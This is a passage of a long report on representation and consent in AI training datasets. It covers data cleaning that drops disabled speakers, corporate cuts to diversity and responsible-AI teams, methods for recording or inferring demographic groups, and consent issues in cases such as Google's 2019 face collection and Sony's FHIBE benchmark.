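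In the clearest example, a data scientist doing routine cleaning of speech recordings found that some were unintelligible. A colleague said they most likely came from people with speech disabilities. Nobody could confirm this and there was no plan for handling such recordings, so the data scientist left them out of the analysis.

This kind of decision can make a later review useless. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 recordings and a data scientist removes 40 as unintelligible. If the recogniser gets 48 of the remaining 960 wrong, its error rate is 5%. If it would also have failed on all 40 removed recordings, its error rate on the full set is 8.8%. A release committee that sees only the 5% has no reason to refuse the model, however much power it has. The data scientist could have kept the 40 recordings in a separate group and reported how many there were, even without knowing how to transcribe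 them.

Staff also disagreed about who had to fix a problem once they had found it. A user-experience manager said her software team and a hardware team passed an accessibility problem between them like "a hot potato". A data scientist's team had built an application for outside customers on another team's model, and people asked who would be responsible if the model's output over-represented some racial groups. A research engineer found the training data that had made an early model show too many people with cerebral palsy and people in wheelchairs, but he never tried to change the data because he thought it would be complicated.

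Experts were hard to keep. The same user-experience manager found an accessibility specialist to help her team, then lost that contact through a reorganisation and layoffs. She did the job informally for six months, adding accessibility to the product's requirements and reminding colleagues about it until the company found some money for a proper role. In 2019, volunteers had created full-time posts in much the same way.

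Moharana and colleagues chose their 25 participants from 81 people who responded to a recruitment message sent partly to accessibility discussion groups. One participant said she had signed up to make it clear that the company needed to do better. The researchers usually interviewed only one person from each team, so they couldn't compare that person's account with their colleagues' accounts. Even so, the interviews show how a company with detailed accessibility rules can still overlook disability.

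### Decisions in small teams

Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 people, most of whom worked in teams of four to 12. The researchers didn't systematically record company size, so some of these teams may have belonged to large companies. Nine participants said that technical staff or domain experts interpreted fairness requirements, seven mentioned groups drawn from several roles, and only four mentioned managers. Only two described supervisors or other stakeholders guiding the work. In one case, a supervisor looked into fairness concerns and assigned tasks to the team.

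On a small team, the engineer who worries about fairness may also be the person who cleans the data, so they can act on a problem without waiting for another department to notice or review it. But that engineer can't easily refuse a manager's request, and the team may not record what it decides. One participant said that there was no documentation and that everything went through internal meetings. When people leave such a team, there may be nobody left who remembers why it excluded a group or who objected.

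Small teams may also lack someone to question a well-meant mistake. One data scientist met with a finance department to define requirements that would keep bias out of a model, such as excluding "special abilities", which probably means disability. Removing that column doesn't guarantee fair treatment, because the model can still pick up disability from related information, such as gaps in employment. If the team also removes it from the test records, it can't check how the model treats disabled people.

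### What companies cut in 2025 and 2026

News reports often confuse diversity programmes, responsible AI teams and safety teams. Diversity programmes deal with how a company hires, trains and treats its own staff. Responsible AI teams deal with the effects of its products. Some AI companies also have safety teams that study catastrophic risks, such as AI helping people make weapons. A cut to one doesn't necessarily affect the others.

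The cuts to diversity programmes are the best documented. In *The Tech DEI Backlash* (2025), Hyrynsalmi, Sánchez-Gordón and colleagues reviewed statements, memos and news coverage about ten leading software companies, which they collected in February 2025. DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion. They classified three of the ten as reducing their programmes:

- Meta told employees that it no longer had a team focused on diversity and would replace its equity and inclusion training. It had already ended its representation goals for women and ethnic minorities. Its chief diversity officer moved to a role in accessibility and engagement.
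- Amazon said in a memo that it was "winding down outdated programs and materials". It had also removed sections on equity for Black people and on LGBTQ+ rights from a web page about its positions.
- Google told staff that it was evaluating changes to its programmes, partly because it is a federal contractor and had to comply with court decisions and presidential orders.

Hyrynsalmi and colleagues classified other companies as defending their programmes (Apple, IBM, Adobe and Salesforce) or keeping them (Microsoft, Alibaba and Oracle), although Oracle seemed to be renaming its own. These labels are rough. The researchers based Microsoft's on a report from October 2024, even though the company had laid off a diversity team earlier that year. One sentence they quote as Apple's defence, about the programme's "obvious risks", reads like an argument from the shareholders who wanted to end it.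 The researchers relied on public material and acknowledge that a company may change a programme's name without changing what it does.

There is less evidence about responsible AI teams. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that in August 2026 Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and into global affairs. It also reports fears that the team will lose access and independence. After the move, the team might well see data and models later, but it could also depend less on the people who want to launch them.

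According to Dent (2026), OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a "streamlining" process. The team assessed potential catastrophic risks, so its reported closure is not evidence of a cut to work on fairness or representation.

Such cuts could plausibly make datasets worse, as many people expect. A company that hires fewer disabled people will have fewer employees who ask why a dataset contains no disabled speakers, and those who remain may be less willing to raise the subject. At the company Moharana and colleagues studied, the employee group for disabled staff collected feedback on products and pressed for accessibility goals in the company's objectives. If a company stopped supporting such a group, its product teams would lose a source of advice.

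However, direct evidence of an effect on datasets is missing. Hyrynsalmi and colleagues examined programmes, not the companies' data. In *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues note that little research has looked at how inequality in the AI workforce may reinforce bias in AI systems. They surveyed 1,260 AI workers, of whom 796 completed the questionnaire, and found that disabled employees had worse experiences at work than others. But the survey ran from November 2023 to March 2024, before the cuts of 2025, and covered workplaces rather than datasets. They cite poor facial analysis for some groups as one example of harm from unrepresentative workforces, but such findings do not show that a different team would have built a better system.

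The closest thing to direct evidence is the account of the user-experience manager who lost her specialist. She attributed the lack of captions in her team's voice product to having no accessibility representative to oversee the work. But this is one manager's explanation, and it concerns captions rather than training data. A proper test would compare who is in a company's datasets before and after a staff cut, and do the same over that period for a similar company that kept its staff.

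### Whether specialists help

The main argument for specialists is that fairness work is difficult and takes time. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who tried to remove bias by deleting or ignoring people's sex in the data, and others who ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what they meant. An engineer with a deadline is unlikely to have time to learn all this. At the company in the disability study, one research manager estimated that 80% of the user-experience staff on his project had no knowledge or experience of accessibility.

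Critics of the arrangement worry that once a company has specialists, everybody else can disown the problem. The title of the paper by Moharana and colleagues captures that attitude. Specialists cannot be present each time somebody deletes a batch of recordings, so the people who build datasets need to recognise when they are making a decision that affects equity. For this reason, many of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed wanted companies to build responsibility into all the work of product teams.

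Spreading the responsibility also risks leaving nobody to take it on. One of the 2019 interviewees said that raising a new issue led straight to the question "Whose job is this?" A researcher in the disability study described technology companies as swinging like a pendulum between central and distributed review.

The two positions can be reconciled by making a product team responsible for the result, including the cost of fixing it, while a specialist supplies the skill. An engineering manager in the disability study wanted this kind of relationship. His team understood accessibility but not machine learning, so it brought in machine-learning experts and asked them to point out its mistakes. He thought this worked but doubted it would scale. A company could make better use of a few specialists by naming the decisions that require one. For instance, nobody might be allowed to discard more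 than 1% of the recordings without asking a specialist. This design is reasonable but unproven, because none of these studies compared the datasets that different arrangements produce.

### Signs of real authority

The best evidence that a team has authority is a record of the team using it. A company might show that a reviewer refused a dataset on a certain date and that the launch moved by six weeks while the team recorded more speakers. A policy that allows refusals is much weaker evidence. At the company in the disability study, exceptions needed approval from senior leaders, so an outsider would also want to know how many they had granted and why. It would also help to know what happened to the reviewer, because colleagues will notice if someone who delays a launch misses the next promotion.

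If reviewers rarely refuse anything, they may be weak, or builders may consult them early and fix problems before the formal review. If they never refuse anything and nobody can point to a recording, label or category that changed because of them, they probably have little influence. Staff should be able to say in advance what would block a launch. One safety analyst said there was no clear line for accessibility problems, so she flagged them when they looked "extra bad". She also said that in some launches she hadn't asked whether the product worked with a screen reader.

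Refusals and delays can also work against equity. One user-experience researcher at the same company wanted to study how employees who used assistive technology got on with its internal support services. The approval process, meant to protect participants, took so long that the team moved on to other priorities and the study never happened. In another case, a safety filter stopped an AI tool from describing sexual images to blind users, although sighted users could see the same images. The safety analyst who reviewed the tool thought the company should go against its own responsible AI policy. A record of refusals should therefore include the reasons and the people affected, so that others can judge whether each refusal protected those people or excluded them.

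## Choosing which groups to count

A reviewer can reject a dataset for leaving out older women only if someone has recorded the age and gender of the people in it. Dataset builders can ask people about their traits, infer the traits from faces, names or ways of speaking, or record nothing. Legal and privacy staff often have a say in this choice, and builders may inherit categories from older databases.

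### Asking, inferring or recording nothing

Asking people which groups they belong to usually produces the most accurate record, and it lets them know the record exists. But many leave the question blank, as Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) point out when comparing the methods in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*. If people who fear discrimination skip the question more often than others, the dataset will seem to contain fewer of them than it does.

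Organisations can infer missing group labels, but less accurately than by asking people. A worker can label each photograph by hand, which costs too much for a large dataset, or a program can guess. Neither method can determine some traits, such as sexuality, from a picture of a face. People have no say in how they are labelled and may never find out. Facebook faced a public backlash when it emerged that the company had inferred its users' "ethnic affinity".

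Guesses are also worse for some groups than for others. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, cite a 2018 finding by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that programs which predict gender from faces are less accurate for Black women. A builder who used such a program to check whether a dataset included enough Black women could get a wrong answer. A program that can only output "man" or "woman" cannot classify anyone as non-binary.

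Even so, an outsider's guess is sometimes the right thing to measure, because much discrimination depends on how others perceive a person. A recruiter who reads the name Alex on a woman's CV may assume she is a man. To study bias in CV screening, Dong and Wang would therefore ask recruiters what gender they perceive from a name or CV, and use the answers to build the estimates.

Dong and Wang distinguish between whether a gender prediction is legitimate and whether it is valid. They consider every gender prediction illegitimate to some degree because it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. Measurements based on these predictions can still be valid, meaning they capture what they are supposed to, when used to study discrimination against people whom others see as women. They are poorly suited to studying discrimination against transgender and non-binary people. Dong and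 Wang would allow gender prediction only where it brings a benefit that no other reasonable method can achieve.

Not recording people's traits is the cheapest option, and it leaves no list of those traits for anyone to steal or misuse. But it protects privacy less than it seems to, because the faces and voices are still in the files, and anyone who obtains them can guess the traits later. It also leaves the builders unable to check whom they have left out.

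### Obstacles that practitioners described in 2020

*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 38 people at 26 organisations who worked on algorithmic fairness or knew the rules on demographic data. Almost all of them described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Thirty-four worked for commercial technology companies, and about 80% of the 38 worked in the United States. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include many technology companies, funded the research.

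Nearly every company that collected its own data had people's gender and age. Few interviewees had access to data on race unless they worked in employment, healthcare or, occasionally, finance, so most did not try to test for racial bias. A product manager at a social media company said that colleagues asked "Where's race?" in response to every assessment.

European data protection law helps explain the difference, because it gives special protection to data on race but not on gender or age. Many companies avoided specially protected data altogether, although few interviewees thought the law banned it completely. Legal and privacy staff also asked whether a team needed new data badly enough to justify the intrusion, and requests often failed at this point.

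Lawyers also worried that if a company found its product worked badly for Black customers and didn't fix it, the finding might help somebody sue. One manager described lawyers weighing the benefits of testing against the risk that the results would leak or come up in litigation. Another expected users to wonder why a company already in trouble over data wanted to know their race, and said that asking them was "kind of off the table". But public anger about a biased service led some companies to start collecting a limited amount of data.

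Companies chose what to improve partly according to what they could count. One manager said that their team prioritised gender when working on the diversity of its datasets because it wasn't allowed to collect data on other characteristics. A researcher said that when they found a product failed for a particular group, the policy team asked why anyone was testing for that when the company had no policy on it. A substantial minority of the interviewees had shelved work after disagreements like this.

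Even when organisations were allowed to ask people about themselves, people didn't always answer. An interviewee in finance said very few customers completed optional surveys. A social media team that wanted to make its search results more diverse asked users whether they would share more about themselves. Users generally said no, and some wondered what the company would stop showing them if they did.

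### Whether the obstacles have eased

Legal and privacy barriers to obtaining demographic data were still common in 2024. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024) is a practice guide for organisations facing these barriers. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *PAI Partner Roundtable*, which announces a discussion of the new guidance, notes that practitioners often struggle to obtain the data.

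The clearest progress is technical. For example, Osoba, He and colleagues, who all did the work at LinkedIn, report in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) that only about 6% of the company's American members have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. Those who answered differ measurably from those who didn't. LinkedIn therefore estimates race from surnames and locations, using census figures. The method gives each person six probabilities, one for each racial or ethnic category, and never assigns a single label.

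The responsible AI team holds the demographic estimates, and the product team holds the results of the system under test. Both teams encrypt their data before a program combines it, and the product team decrypts only the totals for each group. The program then deletes the individual estimates.

LinkedIn also deliberately changes some of the survey answers before using them. A program keeps each answer with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 5) and otherwise replaces it with one of the other five categories at random. The company chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy. If ε is about 1.6, the program keeps half of the answers. Someone who sees a single record can't be sure it is true, but an analyst who knows the probabilities can still correct the totals for a large group.

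Estimated race tends to make real gaps look smaller. Imagine 2,000 people, half from group A and half from group B, who each make one request to a speech recogniser. It gets 10% of group A's requests wrong and 30% of group B's. Surnames and locations divide the people into two sets of 1,000, one of which is 70% group A and the other 70% group B. The recogniser makes 160 errors in the first set and 240 in the second. An analyst who doesn't know anyone's group has to weight each error by the probabilities:

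estimated error, group A = (0.7 × 160 + 0.3 × 240) / 1,000 = 18.4%

estimated error, group B = (0.3 × 160 + 0.7 × 240) / 1,000 = 21.6%

The real gap is 20 percentage points, but the estimated gap is only 3.2. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. It matters because they found little bias in the two ranking systems they tested, and a small measured gap is weak evidence of equal treatment where surnames and locations are poor predictors of race.

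LinkedIn still faces internal obstacles. Its measurements need legal approval, and it excludes residents of some American states because of local privacy laws. It also excludes everyone outside the United States because the method depends on the American census. A team with anonymous voice recordings couldn't use the method, which requires surnames and addresses.

American lenders were already estimating race in this way in 2020. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers, and found that lenders were still wary of collecting actual data on race. Lenders felt able to use estimates because the regulator had indicated in a white paper that this was acceptable. Interviewees said that testing mostly covered race and sex, although the law protects other groups too.

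Many lenders also keep demographic data away from the people who build their models, for fear that somebody will use race in a lending decision. One engineer said that when a model failed a discrimination test, its builders were told to change it but were not allowed to see the analysis, so they didn't know what to change. An interviewee in finance had described much the same arrangement to Andrus and colleagues. Some lenders have begun to let builders run the tests themselves, but progress seems slow.

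Handing the data to a separate organisation might reduce distrust. CDEI's *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer*, a British government report, explores such intermediaries. But Andrus and colleagues warn that the intermediary would have to decide which groups matter and what to do about any bias it found. If the company took little interest, they add, these questions might go unanswered.

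### Categories that builders disagree with

A team that is allowed to collect demographic data still has to choose which categories to use. Zhao and colleagues found that some builders adopted categories that conflicted with their own beliefs. Two of their interviewees pointed out that medical data commonly record gender only as male or female, which erases many people's identities. A builder who combines old hospital records can't fix this by adding a third option, because the hospitals never collected that information.

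Another interviewee divided images by region, using categories such as the United States and Asia, but acknowledged that neither region is homogeneous. A third thought categories should ideally be as fine as possible but had used coarser ones for lack of time and data. Finer categories take longer because the team has to find enough people for each one, and in some places very few people may fit a given category.

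Very fine categories can also be unhelpful to the people they describe. A healthcare practitioner told Andrus and colleagues that a patient with a rare answer can become a group of one, which is too small to learn anything useful from. Placing that patient in a broader group might help doctors more. But broad groups hide differences. Researchers in health and education have tried to separate the populations that American statistics combine as "Asian American and Pacific Islander", because they fear that the combined figures conceal disadvantaged communities. If people are willing to give detailed answers, it is safer to record them and merge categories during the analysis, since nobody can split a broad answer later.

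American categories fit other countries poorly. One interviewee told Zhao and colleagues that race in a South Asian country "does not manifest like it manifests for America". A form with American racial categories would put almost everyone there in the same box and miss divisions that matter locally, such as caste and religion. In Europe, the relevant traits vary by country and include migration status and Roma descent. A manager interviewed for the 2020 study called their company's approach "very U.S. centric".

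The categories are contested within the United States as well. The 1997 federal standard, which LinkedIn still uses, had no category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent. The government added one in 2024 and gave its agencies until March 2029 to adopt it. If a dataset's makers still use the 1997 categories on their form, nobody can tell from the data whether this group is missing.

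The people who design categories bring their own backgrounds to them. In *Products of Positionality*, Scheuerman and Brubaker (2024) attribute the identity concepts in computer vision partly to the positions of the technology workers who shape them. An engineer who has always found the right box on a form may not notice that others can't. One of Zhao and colleagues' interviewees spoke of "this stuff we swim in", which people don't realise is there. The interviewees knew that their backgrounds influenced their decisions but found it hard to say how much this had changed a dataset. Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025) argue in *How Data Workers Shape Datasets* that data workers then interpret the categories in their own ways.

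Partnership on AI (2025) lists the right to self-identification as one of the four principles in its guidelines on demographic data. Zhao and colleagues recommend flexible categories that can hold both a person's own answer and a label from someone else. Researchers could then use the person's answer to study identity and the outside label to study how others perceive them, though they would have to store more sensitive data about each person.

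Readers of a published count should check how the makers obtained it and what each category includes. At one social media company in the 2020 study, "unknown" gender covered both users who had declined to answer and users who had never filled in the field, and "custom gender" didn't necessarily mean non-binary.

### When balanced totals hide a missing group

Suppose a team builds a dataset of 1,000 faces, one for each person, and wants equal numbers of women and men and equal numbers of people with darker and lighter skin. It meets both targets:

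| Invented example | Darker skin | Lighter skin | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Men | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The totals are perfectly balanced, but only 5% of the people are women with darker skin. This could happen if the team got most of its photographs of women from pictures of actresses and most of its photographs of men from pictures of football teams, and the two sources differed in skin tone. The totals would be the same if the dataset contained no darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

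Test results can hide the problem too. Suppose a model fails on 40% of darker-skinned women and 4% of everyone else. If darker-skinned women are 50 of the 500 women tested and 50 of the 500 people with darker skin, the error rate for both groups is 7.6%. A company that counted only women, men, darker-skinned people and lighter-skinned people as groups would find that the model met a 20% error limit for each one.

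The team could avoid this by aiming for 250 people in each of the four combinations, which wouldn't make the dataset any larger. An outsider checking for this problem needs the table's count for each combination, since the totals don't reveal it. Even then, the table has no category for non-binary people, and skin tone is not the same as race.

Counting every combination of traits soon becomes impractical. Andrus and colleagues give the example of five traits with four options each, which produce 4^5 = 1,024 groups. At 250 people per group, a team would need 256,000 people. Some practitioners instead used written feedback from clients and users to identify the groups their systems were failing. This is a sensible way to choose, but it will miss people who stopped using the product without complaining.

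Equal numbers are not always the right target either. One of Zhao and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that a model trained on balanced data has to work in an unbalanced world. This objection applies less to test data, where a team has to over-represent small groups.

### Whether counting does more harm than good

Some critics object to collecting demographic data even when a builder does it carefully. Andrus and Villeneuve describe how counting can hurt the people it is meant to help. A government may demand a company's records and use them to find people it wants to detain or deport. Categories can also force people into identities they reject, and a campaign for fairness can become an excuse for watching disadvantaged communities more closely.

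Data collected for one purpose is often used for another. The dating app Grindr shared its users' HIV status with analytics firms, and once this became known, far fewer users disclosed their status. Some of the people Andrus and colleagues interviewed weren't confident that their own companies would limit fairness data to its original purpose.

Removing names offers limited protection. Partnership on AI's *Social Risks of Use* explains that marginalised people are especially easy to re-identify because fewer others share their combination of traits. A table detailed enough to reveal a shortage of darker-skinned women can therefore also make those women easier to identify, especially if it includes their ages and towns.

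Supporters of counting reply that people cannot correct a disparity they cannot see. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the American public health agency asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but state and local records often left it out. According to Andrus and Villeneuve, these gaps largely hid how particularly vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino people were until the data improved. Opponents feared that collecting the data without a commitment to reduce the inequalities would encourage people to blame those communities for their own poor health.

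A smaller case from the 2020 interviews had a better outcome. A healthcare organisation's model predicted worse results from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for people who spoke English as a second language. Staff investigated and found that part of the problem was a lack of information about sepsis in Spanish. If the organisation had deleted the language field for the sake of equal treatment, it might not have discovered this.

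The healthcare example is persuasive because somebody acted on the result. Dong and Wang argue that even a valid measurement of a disparity may bring no real benefit if it leads to no awareness or action. Andrus and colleagues advise organisations to decide on their goal, and how they will give teams the power to achieve it, before collecting any data. A team could apply this advice by writing down what each answer might change, since it has little reason to ask a question if no answer would change anything. For example, it might promise to recruit more darker-skinned women if it counts fewer than 250.

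Much of the harm comes from records about identifiable people that a company keeps and reuses, while the benefit comes mainly from totals for groups. LinkedIn's practice of deleting individual estimates therefore addresses part of the privacy objection, but not the objections of people who reject the categories or never agreed to let a company guess their race. For groups in serious danger from their own government, not counting may be the better choice. Andrus and Villeneuve suggest small studies and qualitative methods as another way to find disparities. A team could interview people about where a product fails them without building a large database of their traits, but it couldn't use the interviews to check whether a model meets a limit on each group's error rate.

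## Obtaining data and consent

Suppose a team needs photographs of 250 darker-skinned women for its face dataset. It can copy photographs from the web, use ones its customers have already uploaded, license them from a picture agency, or recruit women who agree to take part. These options differ in price, in how much the women know about the dataset, and in whether they can have their photographs removed from it.

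| Route | Who usually approves it | Main costs | Who is often missing | What a person can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping the web | Engineers, unless lawyers rule out a source | Little per item, plus filtering and legal risk | People and languages with little presence online | Pages that no crawler has copied yet; the rest only if the builder accepts removal requests |
| Reusing customer data | Product manager, privacy staff and lawyers | Little per item, plus legal review and engineering | Non-customers, and people who gave up on the product | Often future use, through a setting or by closing an account |
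| Buying licences | Lawyers, purchasing staff and whoever holds the budget | A negotiated fee | People whose work or pictures no seller owns | Usually nothing directly, because the contract is with the seller |
| Recruiting participants | Researchers and lawyers, sometimes with an ethics board | Recruiters, payments, consent forms and checks | People whom recruiters can't reach or the rules exclude | Whatever the consent form promises |

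These are typical arrangements, and large projects often combine several routes.

Scraping the web is cheap, but it yields far more data from some places than from others. Zhao and colleagues interviewed builders in 2023 and 2024, one of whom struggled to find images from the Middle East and Africa but found plenty from India, Japan and the United States. Cleaning the data can then leave out more people. Another builder described quality filters that removed text written in African-American and Hispanic-American ways because it wasn't "perfect English".

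A company that already holds its customers' recordings pays almost nothing to obtain them as training data, but the customers may not realise what they have agreed to. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes people who let voice assistants record them to improve the service. Years later they learned that human contractors were listening, sometimes to intimate conversations that the devices had recorded by accident.

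A licence normally comes from whoever owns the copyright, such as a photographer or a publisher. The people in a licensed photograph may not be asked for consent or paid. Performers with a union can bargain for better terms. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA has agreements with two voice companies, Replica Studios and Narrativ, that let actors opt in or out and give them some say over how the companies use their voices. Pistilli and Trevelin think it is unclear how well these agreements protect actors.

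Recruitment gives people the best chance to refuse, but a team that recruits whoever is nearby will get a narrow dataset. In *Building Better Datasets* (2024), Orr and Crawford report on 2022 interviews with 18 dataset creators, many of them well known. One had filmed people assembling IKEA furniture. Most participants were students from the team's own computer science department, only a quarter were women, and the team couldn't afford to recruit more. An existing program for tracking body positions then did worse on the women in the videos than on the men.

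### Legal permission and informed consent

An organisation has legal permission when the law allows it to use the data. It has informed consent when the person concerned understood the use and freely agreed to it. For example, a wedding photographer might post a picture of a guest under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone copy it on certain conditions. A dataset builder who meets the conditions has the photographer's permission, but the guest may not know that the picture is online. The guest's consent wouldn't be enough on its own either, because the photographer owns the copyright.

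Under European data protection law, consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data, so an organisation can sometimes use it lawfully without asking the people concerned. If the organisation relies on consent, each person must give it freely and by a clear action, must know the specific purpose, and may withdraw it at any time.

Several of the creators in the 2022 interviews had thought mainly about the law. One had worked on YFCC, a huge collection of photographs from Flickr, and said of privacy concerns, "We only addressed them legally." Others later used the collection to build MegaFace, a dataset that companies, governments and police forces used to improve face recognition. A creator of the image collection LAION argued that anything a crawler can reach is already public. A creator of C4, a collection of web text, disagreed, saying that people who post something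 publicly don't necessarily mean it to train a language model.

Orr and Crawford interviewed only two people who had built their datasets at private companies, so the interviews provide little evidence of how company lawyers approach the question. Newer evidence suggests that the gap between permission and consent remains wide, at least in image data. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) examined 27 image datasets that researchers had used to test fairness and found that only four mentioned getting consent from the people pictured. They add that many dataset developers still wrongly assume that a Creative Commons licence takes care of privacy.

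Some builders of scraped datasets accept removal requests, and the website Have I Been Trained? helps people check whether certain datasets include them. But people have to check and request removal themselves, and they may never have heard of the dataset. Requiring developers to disclose their sources doesn't solve this problem, because publishing a list of sources doesn't notify the people in the data.

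### What ethics boards don't review

At an American university, a committee called an institutional review board would normally check a plan to recruit and photograph strangers. These boards' duties come largely from the Common Rule, a federal regulation that mainly covers research that federal agencies fund or conduct. The rule usually does not apply to a company that pays for its own dataset. Much product development would fall outside it regardless of who funds it, because the rule defines research as work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge.

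Scraped data often goes unreviewed, even at a university. The rule protects people when a researcher interacts with them or obtains private information that identifies them. A program that copies public posts interacts with nobody, and a review board may decide that a public post isn't private. Researchers who receive existing, nameless data from a company may not need a full review either, in which case no board asks how the company got it.

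A full review also has limits because, under the Common Rule, boards are not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained as a risk of the research. A board could therefore approve a project that collects images of faces, explains this clearly to participants and pays them well, without considering whether the project will help a police force track people. Companies can hire an independent board or set up their own review.

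### Agreeing to uses that nobody can specify

Even a careful consent form can't list everything a model may later do. Pistilli and Trevelin, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, call this the scope problem. An actor might record sentences for a program that reads audiobooks, and the same model could then imitate the actor endorsing a politician. Ordinary records can also reveal more than people expect. The American retailer Target used purchases such as vitamins and unscented products to guess which customers were pregnant, and sent a teenager advertisements for baby products before her father knew she was pregnant.

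Withdrawing consent is difficult because training spreads the influence of each example through a model's internal numbers, and deleting the original recording leaves those numbers unchanged. Pistilli and Trevelin call this the temporality problem. The French data protection authority recommends that developers who still have the training data retrain their models periodically to honour withdrawal requests, if the burden isn't disproportionate, but retraining a large model is expensive.

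A method called SISA reduces the retraining needed when someone withdraws their data. It divides the data into separate parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. If there are 100 equal parts, the developer has to retrain only the one model that learned from that person's data, and can restart from a version saved before the data was added. SISA is harder to use with very large models, and retraining can't recall a fake recording that somebody has already published.

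Pistilli and Trevelin also describe an "autonomy trap", in which people who agree to share data help to build systems that later limit their choices. For example, a lender might refuse someone a loan based on a model trained partly on their financial history.

They conclude that people can't meaningfully consent to the many outputs their data might make possible. This is true if consent has to cover every output, but it could cover kinds of use. The actor can't foresee each sentence but can allow audiobooks, forbid political advertising and sue a company that breaks the agreement. Such limits offer much less protection once anyone can download the model. Withdrawal is a harder problem, and consent forms should state plainly that withdrawing won't change models already trained. One borrower's refusal also wouldn't stop the lender from training its model on everyone else's records, which is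 a reason to consider collective consent as well.

### Links that break and two years of downloading

Fear of breaking the law can also shape a dataset. One dataset builder interviewed by Zhao and colleagues spent two years collecting data by hand because the sources neither allowed scraping nor offered a way to request data automatically. Downloading by hand complies with a ban on scraping, but it doesn't in itself give the people in the data any more say.

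Another builder consulted an intellectual property lawyer about what the team was allowed to store, which many academic teams couldn't afford to do. A third worked on a clinical dataset and then learned that French privacy law prohibited releasing it. By 2026, at least one organisation that Gopinath and colleagues studied had made such caution formal policy.

To avoid violating copyright, some dataset builders stored only the web addresses of images. Anyone who wanted the dataset had to download the images from the original sites. Over time, people deleted images and websites closed, so links broke.

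Broken links can change who is in a dataset. Suppose a builder publishes links to 1,000 pictures, 800 of people in Europe and 200 of people in Africa. If 10% of the European links and half of the African ones break, 820 pictures remain, and Africa's share falls from 20% to about 12%. The builder then has to find suitable replacements, which is especially hard if the missing pictures were rare.

Some of the creators Orr and Crawford interviewed chose links for a different reason. If people delete their photographs from the original site, later users of the dataset can't download them. A broken link may therefore mean somebody has withdrawn a picture, and restoring the picture from an old copy would override that decision. However, deleting a picture doesn't affect existing copies, and datasets often stay in use even after their makers withdraw them.

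### Google's face collection in 2019

In 2019 Google wanted more darker-skinned faces to train the system that unlocks its Pixel 4 phone. It had a good reason, since earlier systems had recognised darker-skinned people less accurately, partly because their training data contained too few of them.

*Why Did Google Offer Black People $5 to Harvest Their Faces?* (Kahn, 2019) summarises a New York Daily News report about workers for Randstad, a recruitment firm. The workers offered Black people $5 gift cards to complete a demographic survey and play a "selfie game", which involved tasks such as following a dot on a phone screen while the phone recorded their faces. The workers approached students, homeless people and people attending an awards event. Many of these people later said they hadn't known that the legal text they signed allowed this use of their faces.

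Some former workers made more serious allegations, telling the Daily News that Google managers had instructed them to target homeless people, who would be unlikely to understand the agreement or talk to the media. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color* (2019) reproduces a Guardian summary in which contractors describe pressing people to sign the form without reading it.

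Google suspended the project and said it was investigating Randstad. 11Alive's *Google making changes to controversial program* reports that the investigation found violations of company policy and that Google was changing how it gathered face data. The workers, whom Randstad employed, said that Google's managers directed them, but these reports don't establish who gave the instructions.

The signatures may have given Google legal permission, but people who think they are playing a game haven't given informed consent to face recognition. The project also shows how a team can pursue a target for who is in a dataset while neglecting how the data is collected. If managers count only darker-skinned faces, a worker who spends ten minutes explaining the form will look less productive than one who presents the task as a game. A client could discourage such deception by contacting a random sample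 of participants a week later, asking what they thought they had agreed to, and refusing to pay for data from people who had been misled.

Scraping photos from the web would have avoided the deception on the street, but the people pictured still wouldn't have given consent. Kahn notes that earlier in 2019, IBM tried to assemble a more diverse set of a million faces by taking pictures from Flickr and other public sites without asking the people in them.

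### Sony's consent-based benchmark

Sony AI, a research company within the Sony group, built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) to try to get both varied faces and informed consent. Xiang and colleagues described it in *Nature* in November 2025. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Vendors recruited them online and had to pay at least the local minimum wage. The median payment to the people pictured was 12 times that minimum, based on estimates of how long the work took.

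According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), the project's reviewers included Sony's in-house lawyers, outside lawyers, Sony's AI Ethics Office and an independent ethics board. Before signing, participants learned the range of payments, that Sony would share their pictures publicly, and that somebody might misuse the pictures, for instance to make deepfakes. Sony also forbade the vendors to reward people for recruiting friends or to help participants sign up, because participants might have felt rushed through the form.

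The project still excluded residents of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington, probably because of those states' privacy laws, and everyone in mainland China. All the material was in English, so applicants had to answer at least two of three multiple-choice questions correctly. They were allowed two attempts. The one published example has three possible answers. If all the questions did, someone guessing at random would have a 26% chance of passing on the first attempt and a 45% chance over two. The test could turn away willing people and admit some who couldn't understand the form. *Almieyar*, by contrast, used forms written in each speaker's dialect.

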